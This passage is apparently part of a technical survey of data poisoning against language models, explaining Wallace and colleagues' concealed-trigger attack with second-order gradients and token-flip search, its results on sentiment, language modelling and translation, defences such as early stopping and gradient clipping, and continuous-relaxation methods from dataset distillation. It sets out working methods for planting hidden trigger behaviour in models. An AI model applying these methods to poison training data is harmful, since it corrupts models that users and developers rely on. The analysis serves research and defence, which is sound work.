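Let $e$ be the embedding at one position of the poison example. Wallace and colleagues use one-step unrolling, with learning rate $\alpha$ and starting parameters $\theta_0$:

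$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, e).$$

The poison affects the adversarial loss only through $\theta_1$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_e L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = -\alpha\,\big[\nabla_e \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, e)\big]\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1).$$

The last factor is how the adversarial loss would respond to a small change in each parameter after the step. The bracket holds a mixed derivative of the training loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the embedding. It measures how a small change in the embedding changes the training gradient for each parameter. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient. For token A in the worked example, the product is $(0.5, -1)$, the same gradient as before.

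Written out in full, the mixed derivative would be enormous. The main experiment attacked RoBERTa Base, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters and embeddings of 768 numbers, so the matrix would have 768 rows and 125 million columns for every token in the text. Fortunately, the attacker only needs its product with one vector. Call that vector $v = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$ and treat it as a constant. Then

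$$\nabla_e L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = -\alpha\,\nabla_e \big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, e),\, v \big\rangle,$$

which is the gradient of a single number. Standard software can compute it with three backward passes: one for the training gradient, one for $v$, and one back through the first.

In this form, the attack looks a lot like gradient matching, with $v$ as the direction to match. The clean examples in the batch don't contribute to the mixed derivative, since their gradients don't depend on $e$. They affect the attack only by helping determine $\theta_1$, where the attacker computes $v$.

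The name "second-order gradient" refers to the mixed derivative. The attacker still predicts the effect of a token swap with the first-order estimate used for every token flip. A second-order estimate would add $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the old and new embeddings and $H$ is the curvature of the adversarial loss with respect to the embedding. Wallace and colleagues don't compute $H$, which involves third derivatives of the training loss. In the worked example, the estimate picked the wrong token only because it left out the second-order term.

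Apart from curvature, the estimate can also miss a change in which embeddings training adjusts. Training usually adjusts the embedding table, and in a classifier each text affects only the rows for the tokens it contains. Swapping a token therefore changes which row training adjusts, but the gradient describes only a change in the input vector, with training still adjusting the original token's row.

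### Replacing the trigger one token at a time

For the film title, the attacker begins by writing 50 negative sentences that mention the film. These sentences define the adversarial loss, which is low when the model confidently calls them positive. They also serve as starting texts. Each poison example begins as a copy of one of them, with the label "positive" and the title still in place. The search then repeats four steps:

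1. Simulate a training step that includes the current poison example, and compute the second-order gradient.
2. At one position, take the dot product of the gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary, and keep the 50 tokens with the lowest results.
3. Try each of the 50 in that position, simulate a fresh training step on the altered text, and measure the adversarial loss that results.
4. Keep the token with the lowest measured loss.

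The search goes on until no trigger token remains. Step 3 guards against bad estimates, as the shortlist did in the worked example.

An image attacker starts with a harmless picture and makes it more and more effective as a poison, whereas this search starts with text that is already about as strong as a poison can get, a mislabelled sentence that names the film. The no-overlap rule then requires the attacker to replace the tokens that make it strong, and the gradient helps find the replacements that weaken it least. In the published examples, a string of unrelated words replaces the title, and the complaint around it stays the same. The finished poison hides the trigger, but it isn't a clean-label poison because it is still a negative sentence with a positive label.

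The rule is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies to tokens rather than words. RoBERTa's tokeniser gives the capitalised and lower-case forms of a word different tokens, so a lower-case version of a word in the title wouldn't count as overlap.

Each test in step 3 takes a forward and a backward pass over a training batch, a parameter update, and a forward pass over the sentences about the film. The attacker can save a little computation by calculating the clean examples' share of the training gradient once and reusing it for all 50 candidates.

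For a 20-token example, trying 50 candidates at each position takes 1,000 re-evaluations per sweep, about a thousandth of what testing the whole vocabulary would take. An attack with 50 poison examples still needs 50,000 simulated steps to sweep them all once. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) gives the original settings, which use 20,935 updates for a training run, so one sweep takes more than twice as many steps as training the model. An attacker who changes only the roughly seven tokens of the film's title needs about 350 re-evaluations per example, or 17,500 for all 50.

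### Allowing for an unknown victim

The derivation assumes that the attacker knows the victim's parameters and which clean examples share a batch with the poison, which is no more realistic for text than for images. Wallace and colleagues put the poison example into several random batches and averaged the gradients. They also computed the gradient on an ensemble of models, which they had trained on clean data from different random seeds and stopped at different points in training. With $K$ models and $B$ batches, the attacker's gradient is roughly

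$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{KB}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla_e L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_1^{(k,b)}\big).$$

A token scores well on this average only if it helps in most of the simulated situations. The computation grows in proportion to the number of situations, so if the attacker tests every candidate on five models, for example, the 1,000 re-evaluations become 5,000.

Wallace and colleagues always measured success on newly trained models that had played no part in the search. This test is fair but limited, because the victim models resembled the attacker's. They had the same architecture, which Wallace and colleagues justify by arguing that an attacker could probably guess it. In the sentiment experiment, attacker and victim also started from the same public RoBERTa weights, so the attacker had close estimates of most of the victim's parameters before training began. Only the translation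 model started from random values.

None of the models in the ensemble had trained on any poison, either. A real victim model trains on the same poison examples repeatedly, and their gradients shrink as it learns to fit them. A single training step from a clean model can't measure how much of the poison's effect remains after the gradients shrink.

### Results on three tasks

| Task | Training data | Behaviour the attacker wants | Poisons containing the trigger | No-overlap poisons |
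|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,439 examples | Negative sentences about the James Bond film count as positive | 100% with 50 poisons | 49% with 50 poisons |
| Language modelling | About 50,000 Reddit comments | "Apple iPhone" leads to negative text | Effective only from 50 poisons upward | Nearly 20% with 150 poisons |
| Translation | 160,239 German–English sentence pairs | "Iced coffee" in German becomes "hot coffee" in English | 100% with more than 30 poisons | Over 40% with up to 150 poisons, under a relaxed rule |

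For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues took 100 negative sentences from the validation set, replaced the main noun phrase of each with the trigger, and counted how many the poisoned model classified as positive. They also tried two other phrases as triggers: the conference name "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor", which they expected to be hard to make the model treat as positive. Fifty poisons containing the trigger worked every time for all three phrases, while the success of the no-overlap poisons varied by phrase. They tested only three phrases because evaluating each one required training dozens of models.

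Ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so the usual checks would not have revealed the attack. With only 100 test sentences, the 49% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The fifty poison examples are only 0.07% of the training set, but most of that set consists of sentence fragments. They make up 0.7% of the roughly 7,000 full sentences.

Language modelling has no labels, so the attacker has to define success differently. Wallace and colleagues wrote 100 scathing statements about the iPhone and defined the adversarial loss to be low when the model gave high probability to everything in them except the trigger. They then had the poisoned model continue "Apple iPhone" 100 times and judged the results by hand. Small numbers of poisons had little effect even when they named the iPhone, so this was a harder target.

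The published no-overlap examples for this task keep the complaint but replace the brand and product with other names, including those of a rival company and another gadget. A model might learn from these that phones in general are terrible. Wallace and colleagues generated text only after "Apple iPhone", so a model that produced negative text about every phone would also have counted as a success.

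Translation was the hardest of the three tasks, and they gave the search more freedom. The poison examples could contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot". The search changed the English side until it met this rule, then changed the German side. The German for iced coffee is a single word, *Eiskaffee*, and in the published examples the search replaced only the front of it, leaving most of the word for coffee in place. To reach 150 poisons, they repeated the same examples several times in the training data. They counted only exact matches for "hot coffee" as successes, and the attack succeeded on just over 40% of the 36 test sentences, or about 15. They also tried to turn "beef burger" into "fish burger".

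### Why poisons without the trigger do worse

Working with discrete text may explain some of the drop from 100% to 49%, but the comparison also includes the effect of concealing the trigger. Wallace and colleagues wrote the poisons containing the trigger without any search, whereas the no-overlap poisons had to omit the trigger and be found by a search over tokens.

A simple model shows that concealment alone can be very costly. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, consider a classifier that gives each phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose an example has the label "positive". If $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger appears in it, $w_T$ the trigger's weight and $s$ the total score of the text, then

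$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}}.$$

Wan and colleagues use the formula to choose strong poisons, which should repeat the trigger and get a very negative score from the model. No-overlap poisons have $x_T = 0$, so by the same formula, training on them doesn't move the trigger's weight, however they are optimised. The no-overlap attack would therefore fail against this classifier even if the attacker could replace words with any vectors.

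Neural networks are vulnerable because they process different words with shared parameters, so training on one text changes the layers that process every other text. The attacker tries to find a text that, when trained on, also changes the model's predictions for the trigger. One possible mechanism is feature collision, in which the model represents the poison and the target in nearly the same way. Shafahi and colleagues exploited this with images. Wallace and colleagues looked for it in text by plotting the model's internal representations of 10 poison examples, 20 test sentences with the film title and 700 ordinary training examples. Before poisoning, many of the poison examples were farther from the test sentences than ordinary examples were. After poisoning, some were close. Collision is therefore not the only reason the attack works, and the rest of the mechanism remains unclear.

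Another experiment would help separate the effect of concealing the trigger from that of searching over tokens. The attacker would replace the trigger with freely optimised vectors instead of tokens. If these poisons also succeeded about half the time, concealment would explain most of the gap. A success rate close to 100% would mean that the token search was responsible.

The other experiment would replace the trigger with random tokens to measure how much the gradient contributes. Wallace and colleagues compared their poisons with an unpoisoned model and with poisons containing the trigger, but neither comparison isolates the gradient's effect. Fifty negative sentences with positive labels and garbled subjects might do some damage whatever tokens are in the garbled part. There is reason to doubt the gradient's contribution, because random numbers did about as well as the gradient in one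 of Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests of text searches.

The best additional evidence comes from the 2022 paper on identifying an attack's target, which reran Wallace and colleagues' code to test a defence. In this version, the attacker wanted to flip the model's prediction for one film review. There was no phrase to hide, and the search could keep any amount of the review's text. Over eight target reviews, with 50 poisons for each and the same type of model and data set, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time. The paper's sample poisons preserve much of the original review, with some synonyms and garbled fragments.

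So the same token search works very well when its poisons may resemble the target. This suggests that concealment accounted for much of the difficulty in the original experiment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because flipping one known review is easier than flipping 100 unseen sentences, and near-copies of the review with the wrong label would probably have worked without any search. In the same set of tests, an attack on images succeeded 77.9% of the time, also with 50 poisons, but the image attacker had to keep the labels correct and the changes small, so the comparison doesn't show that text is easier to attack. To test attackers who try to evade the defence, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* used the image attack, partly because replacing discrete tokens gives an attacker less flexibility.

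### Stopping training early

Wallace and colleagues found that a victim can weaken the attack by stopping training early. Ordinary accuracy on the sentiment task rose quickly and then levelled off, while the poisons' success rate kept climbing slowly, so a victim who stops soon after accuracy levels off keeps most of that accuracy and avoids some of the poison's effect. A likely reason is that thousands of ordinary examples agree about what "boring" means, while only 50 poison examples push the model towards the attacker's goal, so the poison takes more passes through the data to have its effect.

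Wan and colleagues poisoned a 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. After the usual ten passes through the data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the trigger. After two passes, it misclassified 21.4%, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten. Training for all ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate was less effective, with 29.9% misclassified and accuracy 8% lower.

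A 4.5% drop is large for a defence against an attack that may never come. The victim also can't tell when to stop, because measuring the attack's progress requires knowing the trigger. The defence may also weaken as models grow, since Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed less training to reach the same error rate.

Both studies measured early stopping on poisons that contain the trigger. No-overlap poisons work through weaker, indirect effects, so they may well need even more training to succeed. If so, early stopping would work better against them, but this is a guess.

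In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) defended against poisoning by limiting the length of each training example's gradient and adding random noise. If the maximum length is $c$ and the batch holds $n$ examples, one poison example can lower the adversarial loss by at most about $\alpha c \|v\| / n$ in a step, whatever words the attacker chooses. In one test, on a network that sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, limiting the gradients cut the attack's success from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by half a point. With the full method, training took about 2.2 times as long. Xu and colleagues discuss the no-overlap attack, but their tests have the same gap, because all the poisons they used contained the trigger.

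### Few successors

Hardly anyone has repeated the no-overlap experiments or extended the search to larger models. The 2022 rerun used the original model and data set and dropped the concealment. The attack's code is still online, but Wallace, in *data-poisoning*, marks it as deprecated in favour of newer work. One reason is the computation required. By 2023, Wan and colleagues considered higher-order gradients computationally intractable for their experiments, which involved models of more than 10 billion parameters and many tasks at once. They instead selected existing sentences that mention the trigger, giving up the concealment that had made the search necessary.

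Later methods that resemble this search mostly keep only half of it. Those that keep the token flips often avoid the mixed derivative. One such method makes *unlearnable examples*, which are texts that their owner has altered so that a model trained on them learns a useless shortcut instead of the content. The owner wants the model's training loss to be low, because a model that has found a shortcut has little left to learn. Training the model lowers the same loss, so the owner can alternate between training a model and swapping words to reduce its current loss, using an ordinary gradient to choose the words.

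*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) works this way and allows one substitution per text, chosen from words of similar meaning. *TextCloak* (2026) presents this scheme as the classic approach but uses reinforcement learning instead, learning which changes work from the rewards they earn. Among recent token-flip methods, the trace-rewriting work described above is closest to Wallace and colleagues' search because it uses the gradient of a trained model's test loss.

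Other work also differentiates through training but doesn't use flips. Recent results of this kind suggest that Wallace and colleagues simulated training too crudely. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, one model rewrites Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 then trains on the results. One experiment aimed to make the changes in a small patch of GPT-2's weights form a six-by-seven-pixel picture of the number 67. The rewriting model was rewarded using gradients through 1, 8 or 96 steps of GPT-2's training, and the test always used 96 steps. Only the rewards that covered all 96 steps produced a perfect picture. When the goal was to shrink the weights instead, the one-step version soon stopped improving.

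The choice of training algorithm mattered even more. The rewards worked when the simulated training used Adam but failed when it used plain gradient descent, even if the model later trained on the finished texts with Adam. With one step of plain gradient descent, the reward for a text reduces to the dot product between its training gradient and the gradient of the goal, which is essentially the quantity in Wallace and colleagues' derivation. With one step of Adam, the rewarded model learned to write in whichever language the goal favoured, although its instructions never mentioned translation.

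Wallace and colleagues' formula uses a plain gradient step, but the training settings listed for their sentiment attack use Adam. A poison example can line up well with the attacker's goal in the raw gradient and less well after Adam rescales it. Simulating Adam might therefore improve the token search considerably. However, these experiments scored whole texts rather than single-token replacements, so they don't show how much the estimates for individual tokens would improve.

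*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to the much larger data sets used for pre-training, the stage where a language model learns from general text. The attacker searches for poison sequences whose training gradient resembles that of a secret sequence, which the model should learn even though it never appears in the training data. This method doesn't flip tokens either. The attacker optimises continuous probabilities over the vocabulary and converts them into tokens only at the end.

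## What is lost when optimised vectors are turned back into words?

*Winter Soldier* puts off the choice of tokens until the optimisation is over. The general name for this approach is *continuous relaxation*: during the optimisation, each position in the text may hold an arbitrary vector or a mixture of tokens instead of a single token. The most direct version uses arbitrary vectors. The attacker starts with the embeddings of an ordinary text and optimises their numbers as if they were pixels. A final step, *projection*, turns the result back into actual tokens. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $E$ is the set of all token embeddings, the simplest projection picks the nearest one:

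$$z_j = \arg\min_{e \in E} \|x_j - e\|.$$

The optimisation usually works very well. The projection then destroys much of what it achieved, and in some tests all of it.

### Why rounding does so much damage

The attacker's objective does not keep the vectors near tokens. In the worked example with four tokens, the adversarial loss was $-(1-a)b$, which has no lower limit, so an attacker who keeps taking small steps from token A ends up far from all four tokens. At about $(-4, 4.9)$, the loss has fallen from −0.5 to −24.5. Projection then replaces the vector with the nearest token, C, which has a loss of −1.5. C happens to be the best token available, but 96% of the improvement is still lost.

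In a longer text, the errors from rounding each position separately can add up. Suppose a text has 20 positions that each hold a single number, the only two tokens are at 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the sum of the positions and 12. If every position starts at the same value, gradient descent ends with 0.6 everywhere, for a loss of 0. Each 0.6 then rounds to 1, so the projected text has a sum of 20 and a loss of 64. Twelve ones and eight zeros would also have a loss of 0, but rounding each position separately can't produce that mix from identical values.

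A short calculation gives the general case. Let $r_j = z_j - x_j$ be the shift that the projection causes at position $j$. If the optimisation has reached a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and the main part of the change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \sum_k r_j^{\top} H_{jk}\, r_k,$$

where $H_{jk}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to positions $j$ and $k$. Nearest-token projection makes each $r_j$ as short as possible and ignores $H$. A short shift in a direction where the loss curves steeply can do more harm than a long shift in a flat direction. A text of 20 tokens also has 190 pairs of positions whose shifts can interact, because a language model processes each token in the context of others. Rounding shifts on images are short enough to keep the whole sum small, but those between token embeddings may be too long even for this approximation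 to hold.

### Training examples made of vectors

The clearest measurements come from a field with a harmless purpose. Text dataset distillation looks for a few synthetic examples that train a model about as well as a large real dataset does. Like a poisoner, the researcher is searching for training text with a chosen effect on the trained model, but here the effect is good accuracy. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation*, trace the idea to work on images by Wang and colleagues in 2018, which solves

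$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \ell\big(x_{\text{real}};\; \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}; \theta_0)\big).$$

This is one-step unrolling, with the loss on real data in place of the adversarial loss.

The first versions for text appeared in 2021 and optimised word embeddings. One, by Sucholutsky and Schonlau, also replaced each optimised vector with the nearest word, which produced strings of unrelated words. *DiLM* (Maekawa, Kosugi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the method and was the first paper to measure how well such strings train a model. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, and five synthetic examples per class.

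| Task | Full real dataset | Optimised vectors | The same vectors as nearest tokens | Random real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 92.7 | 89.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 89.6 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? (MNLI) | 86.7 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 35.6 |

Ten sequences of vectors trained BERT to judge film reviews almost as well as 67,000 real examples did. After the vectors were projected back into words, the same ten examples left BERT at 50.2% accuracy, about chance for two classes, and ten real reviews picked at random were more useful. On the three-class task, projected text scored 33.4%, which is also about chance. Chance isn't 50% for the QQP scores because they average accuracy with another measure.

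The comparison with real reviews makes the vectors look somewhat better than they are. The 2021 method also optimised the labels and the learning rate of each training step, so it fitted the vectors to one training schedule. Maekawa and colleagues concluded that the vectors had overfitted at the embedding level. The vectors are also useless for training any model with a different embedding table.

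Later methods mostly produce readable text by no longer optimising vectors. DiLM trains a small language model to generate the examples. In each round, the model generates a batch of sentences, and the method weights each sentence's training loss by the probability of generating it. The model is trained to make the gradient of this weighted loss match the gradient from real data. The match depends smoothly on the probabilities, so training can make the sentences that improve it more likely. With five generated sentences per class, BERT reached 72.5% on film reviews, compared with 65.2% when the same language model was trained without gradient matching and 70.8% for carefully selected real reviews. That is far better than the projected vectors, but still 17 points below the original optimised vectors.

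*TAKE* (Vo, Nguyen and Gupta, 2026) has a language model write 5,000 candidates and then selects those that best represent the real data, giving more weight to real examples that a model learns easily. With 20 examples per class, BERT reached 81.2% on film reviews, about the same as DiLM's 80.3%.

### A vector near a token can still behave differently

If drift is the problem, the attacker could penalise vectors for moving away from tokens. An experiment on GPT-2 shows why this may not help. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed in front of a model's input to make it perform a task. The model's parameters stay fixed. For each task, they chose a target text that had nothing to do with it and minimised

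$$\ell(p) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \|p_j - e_j\|^2,$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task, $e_j$ is the embedding of the target text's $j$-th token, $L$ is the length and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. There were five classification tasks and 62 target texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some of them random sentences.

On four of the five tasks, when the average prompt was turned back into words, at least 94% of them matched its target text, and the prompt lost at most 2% of the accuracy of an unrestricted one. In one case the vectors turned back into exactly a line of code that keeps a number within a range. Those vectors made GPT-2 sort film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, as good as the average unrestricted prompt.

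Infinitely many vectors project to the same token. Two vectors near "sheep" both become "sheep", but a deep network can respond to them quite differently. Khashabi and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy when the vectors had to stay near an irrelevant text. The loss was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the loss was about 1.5% whether the target text correctly described the task or was irrelevant. Only very short prompts were hard to match to the target text. With four tokens, fewer than 60% of the words matched.

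A distance penalty can therefore bring the vectors close to tokens and the attack can still fail, because the vectors' effect comes from the small remaining offset, which the projection removes. The experiment concerned prompts, whereas a poison example works through training, but in both cases many vectors map to the same token.

### Rounding inside the loop

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, kept the vectors but rounded them repeatedly during the optimisation, so that later steps could respond to the damage. Their method, GRADMM, is another form of dataset distillation. It looks for a set $S$ of synthetic examples that solves

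$$\min_{S} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(S;\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \ell(D_{\text{real}};\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s \in V^n, \;\; \mathrm{ppl}(s) \le \tau \;\; \text{for every } s \in S.$$

The objective is gradient matching, and the target is the direction of the gradient of the real data $D_{\text{real}}$. The first condition requires every example to be $n$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$. The second limits the example's *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. High perplexity suggests that the text is unnatural.

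To solve this, GRADMM keeps two copies of the text. The copy $X$ consists of free vectors, the copy $Z$ consists only of token embeddings, and the method gradually pushes the two together. It borrows the procedure from a standard optimisation technique of the 1970s, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Writing $f(X)$ for the matching objective, each round makes three updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
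X &\leftarrow \arg\min_X \; f(X) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|X - Z + \Lambda/\rho\|^2 \\
Z &\leftarrow \mathrm{project}(X + \Lambda/\rho) \\
\Lambda &\leftarrow \Lambda + \rho\,(X - Z)
\end{aligned}$$

The first update improves the gradient match while pulling the vectors towards the current tokens, with a strength set by $\rho$. The second chooses new tokens. The third keeps a running total, $\Lambda$, of how far apart the copies have been. If a vector stays on the same side of its token for several rounds, the total grows and pulls the vector back harder. It also shifts the point that the second update projects, so the method may switch to a token on that side. After the last round, GRADMM projects $X$ once more and outputs the tokens.

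GRADMM matches gradients only at the model's parameters before fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by arguing that fine-tuning moves the parameters very little. They prove that if the two gradients differ by at most $\epsilon$ at the start, they differ by at most $\epsilon + 2\beta\delta$ after the parameters have moved a distance $\delta$, where $\beta$ limits how sharply the losses curve. GRADMM also uses only the last layer's gradient. Using all layers took 4.6 hours instead of 2, needed more than twice the memory, and gave slightly lower accuracy.

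One version of the projection takes the nearest token at each position separately. The other works from left to right. At each position, a language model lists the 200 most likely next tokens given those already chosen, and the method picks the one nearest to the optimised vector. This rules out more than 99% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Judged by distance alone, the second version is worse, because its choice can never be closer to the vector than the nearest token in the full vocabulary and is usually further away.

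Restricted projection can still turn a positive review into a negative one or spoil the gradient match, so GRADMM produces more examples than it needs and filters them. On SST-2 film reviews, the unfiltered set of 200 examples gave an accuracy of 88.1%. Removing the examples that a language model judged to have the wrong sentiment label left 169 and raised accuracy to 89.4%. Keeping only the 100 with the lowest matching loss didn't change the accuracy. Finally, removing the worst examples from the class with the higher average loss left 68 and raised accuracy to 90.0%.

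### Why did readable text work better?

The tests used Phi, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters that classified 69.6% of the film reviews correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GRADMM's texts raised its accuracy to 90.0% with restricted projection and 80.8% with nearest-token projection. The texts had log-perplexities of 5.2 and 13.3 respectively, compared with 5.5 to 7.7 for real reviews. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a log-perplexity of about 10.8, so the language model used for scoring predicted the nearest-token texts less well than uniform guessing would.

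Requiring fluency can help GRADMM, even though it rules out some texts that might have worked. An extra condition can't make the best possible text any better, but GRADMM doesn't find that text, and the condition can steer its imperfect search away from bad choices.

The number of examples doesn't explain the gap. The nearest-token version had 57 examples left after filtering and the restricted version 68, but GRADMM reached 88.3% with only 20. A better explanation is that restricted projection requires each token to fit those before it, so the rounding partly accounts for how the model processes tokens together. Fluent text also resembles the model's training data, and its gradient may stay aligned with that of real reviews for longer as the parameters change. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

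The task itself may matter more than both, because a fluent film review with the correct label already teaches a model to recognise sentiment, whatever its gradient. Training on 100 reviews that a language model wrote on request, without gradient matching, gave 88.0%, and training on 100 random real reviews gave 89.7%. GRADMM's 90.0% is hardly an improvement on these figures. Its advantage was much larger with five examples, where it scored 87.0%, compared with 73.2% for the reviews written on request. Part of that lead may come from the filter, which measures the matching loss of finished texts. Applying restricted projection and the filter to random vectors would show how much the optimised vectors contribute.

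A poisoner can't count on the same benefit. Ordinary sentences about other subjects don't teach a model to like a particular James Bond film, so a no-overlap poison has to do something that fluent text normally doesn't. The 200 most likely tokens may include none that helps. GRADMM's result shows that readability can help when natural text already has the chosen effect, but leaves open what happens when readability and the effect conflict.

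Even the nearest-token version did better here than in the experiment with BERT, where projection left accuracy at chance. This could be because GRADMM rounds throughout the optimisation, because it discards examples with the wrong label, or because Phi could already judge many reviews correctly before training.

Restricted projection doesn't guarantee good writing. One synthetic review labelled positive describes a viewer who was "on the point of wanting to leave the entire time", and several tweets stop in the middle of a sentence. But the texts work on other models, which is an important advantage over vectors. Twenty examples made with Phi trained Llama-3.2-1B to 89.4% and OPT-1.3B to 87.0% on the film reviews. Random real reviews gave 88.4% and 88.7%.

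### Converting a whole document at once

Some models represent a whole document by a single vector, and an attacker can optimise that vector and have another model write a text to match. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on networks of scientific papers. The victim's model sorts papers by topic, using the text of each paper and of the papers it is linked to. The attacker adds fake papers linked to real ones so that the model misclassifies the real ones. The victim has already trained the model on clean data, so this isn't poisoning, but the problem of turning vectors back into words is similar.

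Earlier attacks of this kind inserted vectors directly, which nobody could do by uploading a paper. Lei and colleagues converted the vectors into text with Vec2Text, a model that writes a draft, compares the draft's embedding with the desired vector and revises the draft. Here it made up to 20 revisions. The table gives the victim's accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column is the share of the drop in accuracy that remained after conversion.

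| Network | No attack | Strongest attack with vectors | Strongest attack with converted text | Damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 38% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9 | 21.5 | 64.8 | 20% |
| PubMed | 87.9 | 38.3 | 58.6 | 59% |

When Vec2Text converted the optimised vectors into text, the embeddings of that text were often far from the original vectors. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed. Vec2Text had been trained on the embeddings of normal texts, which the optimised vectors resembled only in length.

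Lei and colleagues then added a term to the objective that pulls the vectors towards those of real papers. The similarity rose to 0.67 on Cora and 0.59 on PubMed. Accuracy under the strongest text attack fell from 71.4% to 65.8% on Cora. On PubMed it barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.6%, and some other versions of the attack became weaker. The results were mixed because the new term made the conversion more faithful but the vectors themselves less harmful. The texts also remained incoherent. Asking GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers without using vectors produced coherent text, but lowered accuracy on Cora only to 80.8%.

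Conversion worked much better when the victim represented each paper as a list of zeros and ones showing which words from a fixed 500-word vocabulary it contains. The attacker uses the gradient to decide which entries to flip, much like a token flip, and a language model then writes a text that contains the required words and avoids the others. In one version on Cora, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.3%, and in general the texts did about as much damage as the lists they came from. Almost nothing is lost, because the attacker only produces lists that a text can have.

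A longer list of required words makes this attack stronger in theory, but the language model leaves more of them out. On Cora and CiteSeer, the texts did the most damage when the attacker required about 10% of the words on the list. The same texts were much weaker against a victim model that used ordinary embeddings. Its accuracy on Cora fell only from 87.2% to 78.2%.

### Using the vectors without converting them

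Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* that the vectors themselves are effective on larger models. They optimised vectors as training inputs for six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whereas Ogawa and colleagues had found no text distillation method that used a model above 1.5 billion. Their method starts from the embeddings of ordinary web text, estimates how a training update on the vectors would change the loss on a set of real examples, and adjusts the vectors to lower that loss. It resembles gradient matching but uses the gradients of the model's internal activations, which made it about four times as fast as a version of GRADMM that used every layer.

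| Training input for Qwen3-14B | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.9 | 93.9 | 64.6 |
| Random vectors | 77.9 | 90.1 | 62.6 |
| Real text | 80.9 | 95.9 | 66.8 |
| Optimised vectors | 81.2 | 97.1 | 66.6 |

The optimised vectors did about as well as the text they started from, and slightly better in mathematics. The scores for the trained models are averages of three runs, so the smallest differences mean little. Random vectors made the model worse than no fine-tuning, so the optimisation must have preserved or added something useful. The training examples were still partly readable, because only the inputs had changed and the model still had to predict the next token of the original web text at each position.

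This need not contradict GRADMM's result, where readable text was better, because the two experiments compare different things. Zhang and colleagues compared text with vectors that never went through a projection, a step they left out even in their version of GRADMM. Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tokens. Both results make sense if a model can learn well from vectors that match no token and fluency helps only when those vectors have to be replaced with words.

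An attacker who supplies text has to replace the optimised vectors with real tokens. Zhang and colleagues projected one example, a school mathematics problem, onto tokens to show what it looked like, and got a jumble of word fragments in several scripts. They didn't train a model on the projected tokens, so nobody knows how much of the vectors' benefit would have survived.

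## Can optimising token probabilities avoid that loss?

Vectors that can take any value tend to end up far from every token. Another kind of continuous relaxation prevents this by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens. The attacker gives every token in the vocabulary a weight of at least 0, with the weights at each position adding up to 1. The model then reads the weighted average of the embeddings:

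$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j\, e_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the weight of token $j$, $e_j$ is its embedding and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. If one token has all the weight, the average is simply that token's embedding. The weights also form a probability distribution, so the attacker can draw actual tokens from them at the end.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_j$ is $e_j^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the gradient at the current average. The token flip ranks replacements by the same dot product, but it moves all of a position's weight to a new token at once. An attacker who works with mixtures can move one percent of the weight, recompute the gradient and adjust the next step.

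Optimising token probabilities is enough to solve the worked example with four tokens. A mixture can't leave the area between the tokens, and the loss in that area is never lower than at C, the best token. The gradient at A still ranks B first, but once about 8% of the weight has moved from A to B, the new gradient ranks C ahead of B, and small steps then lead to C.

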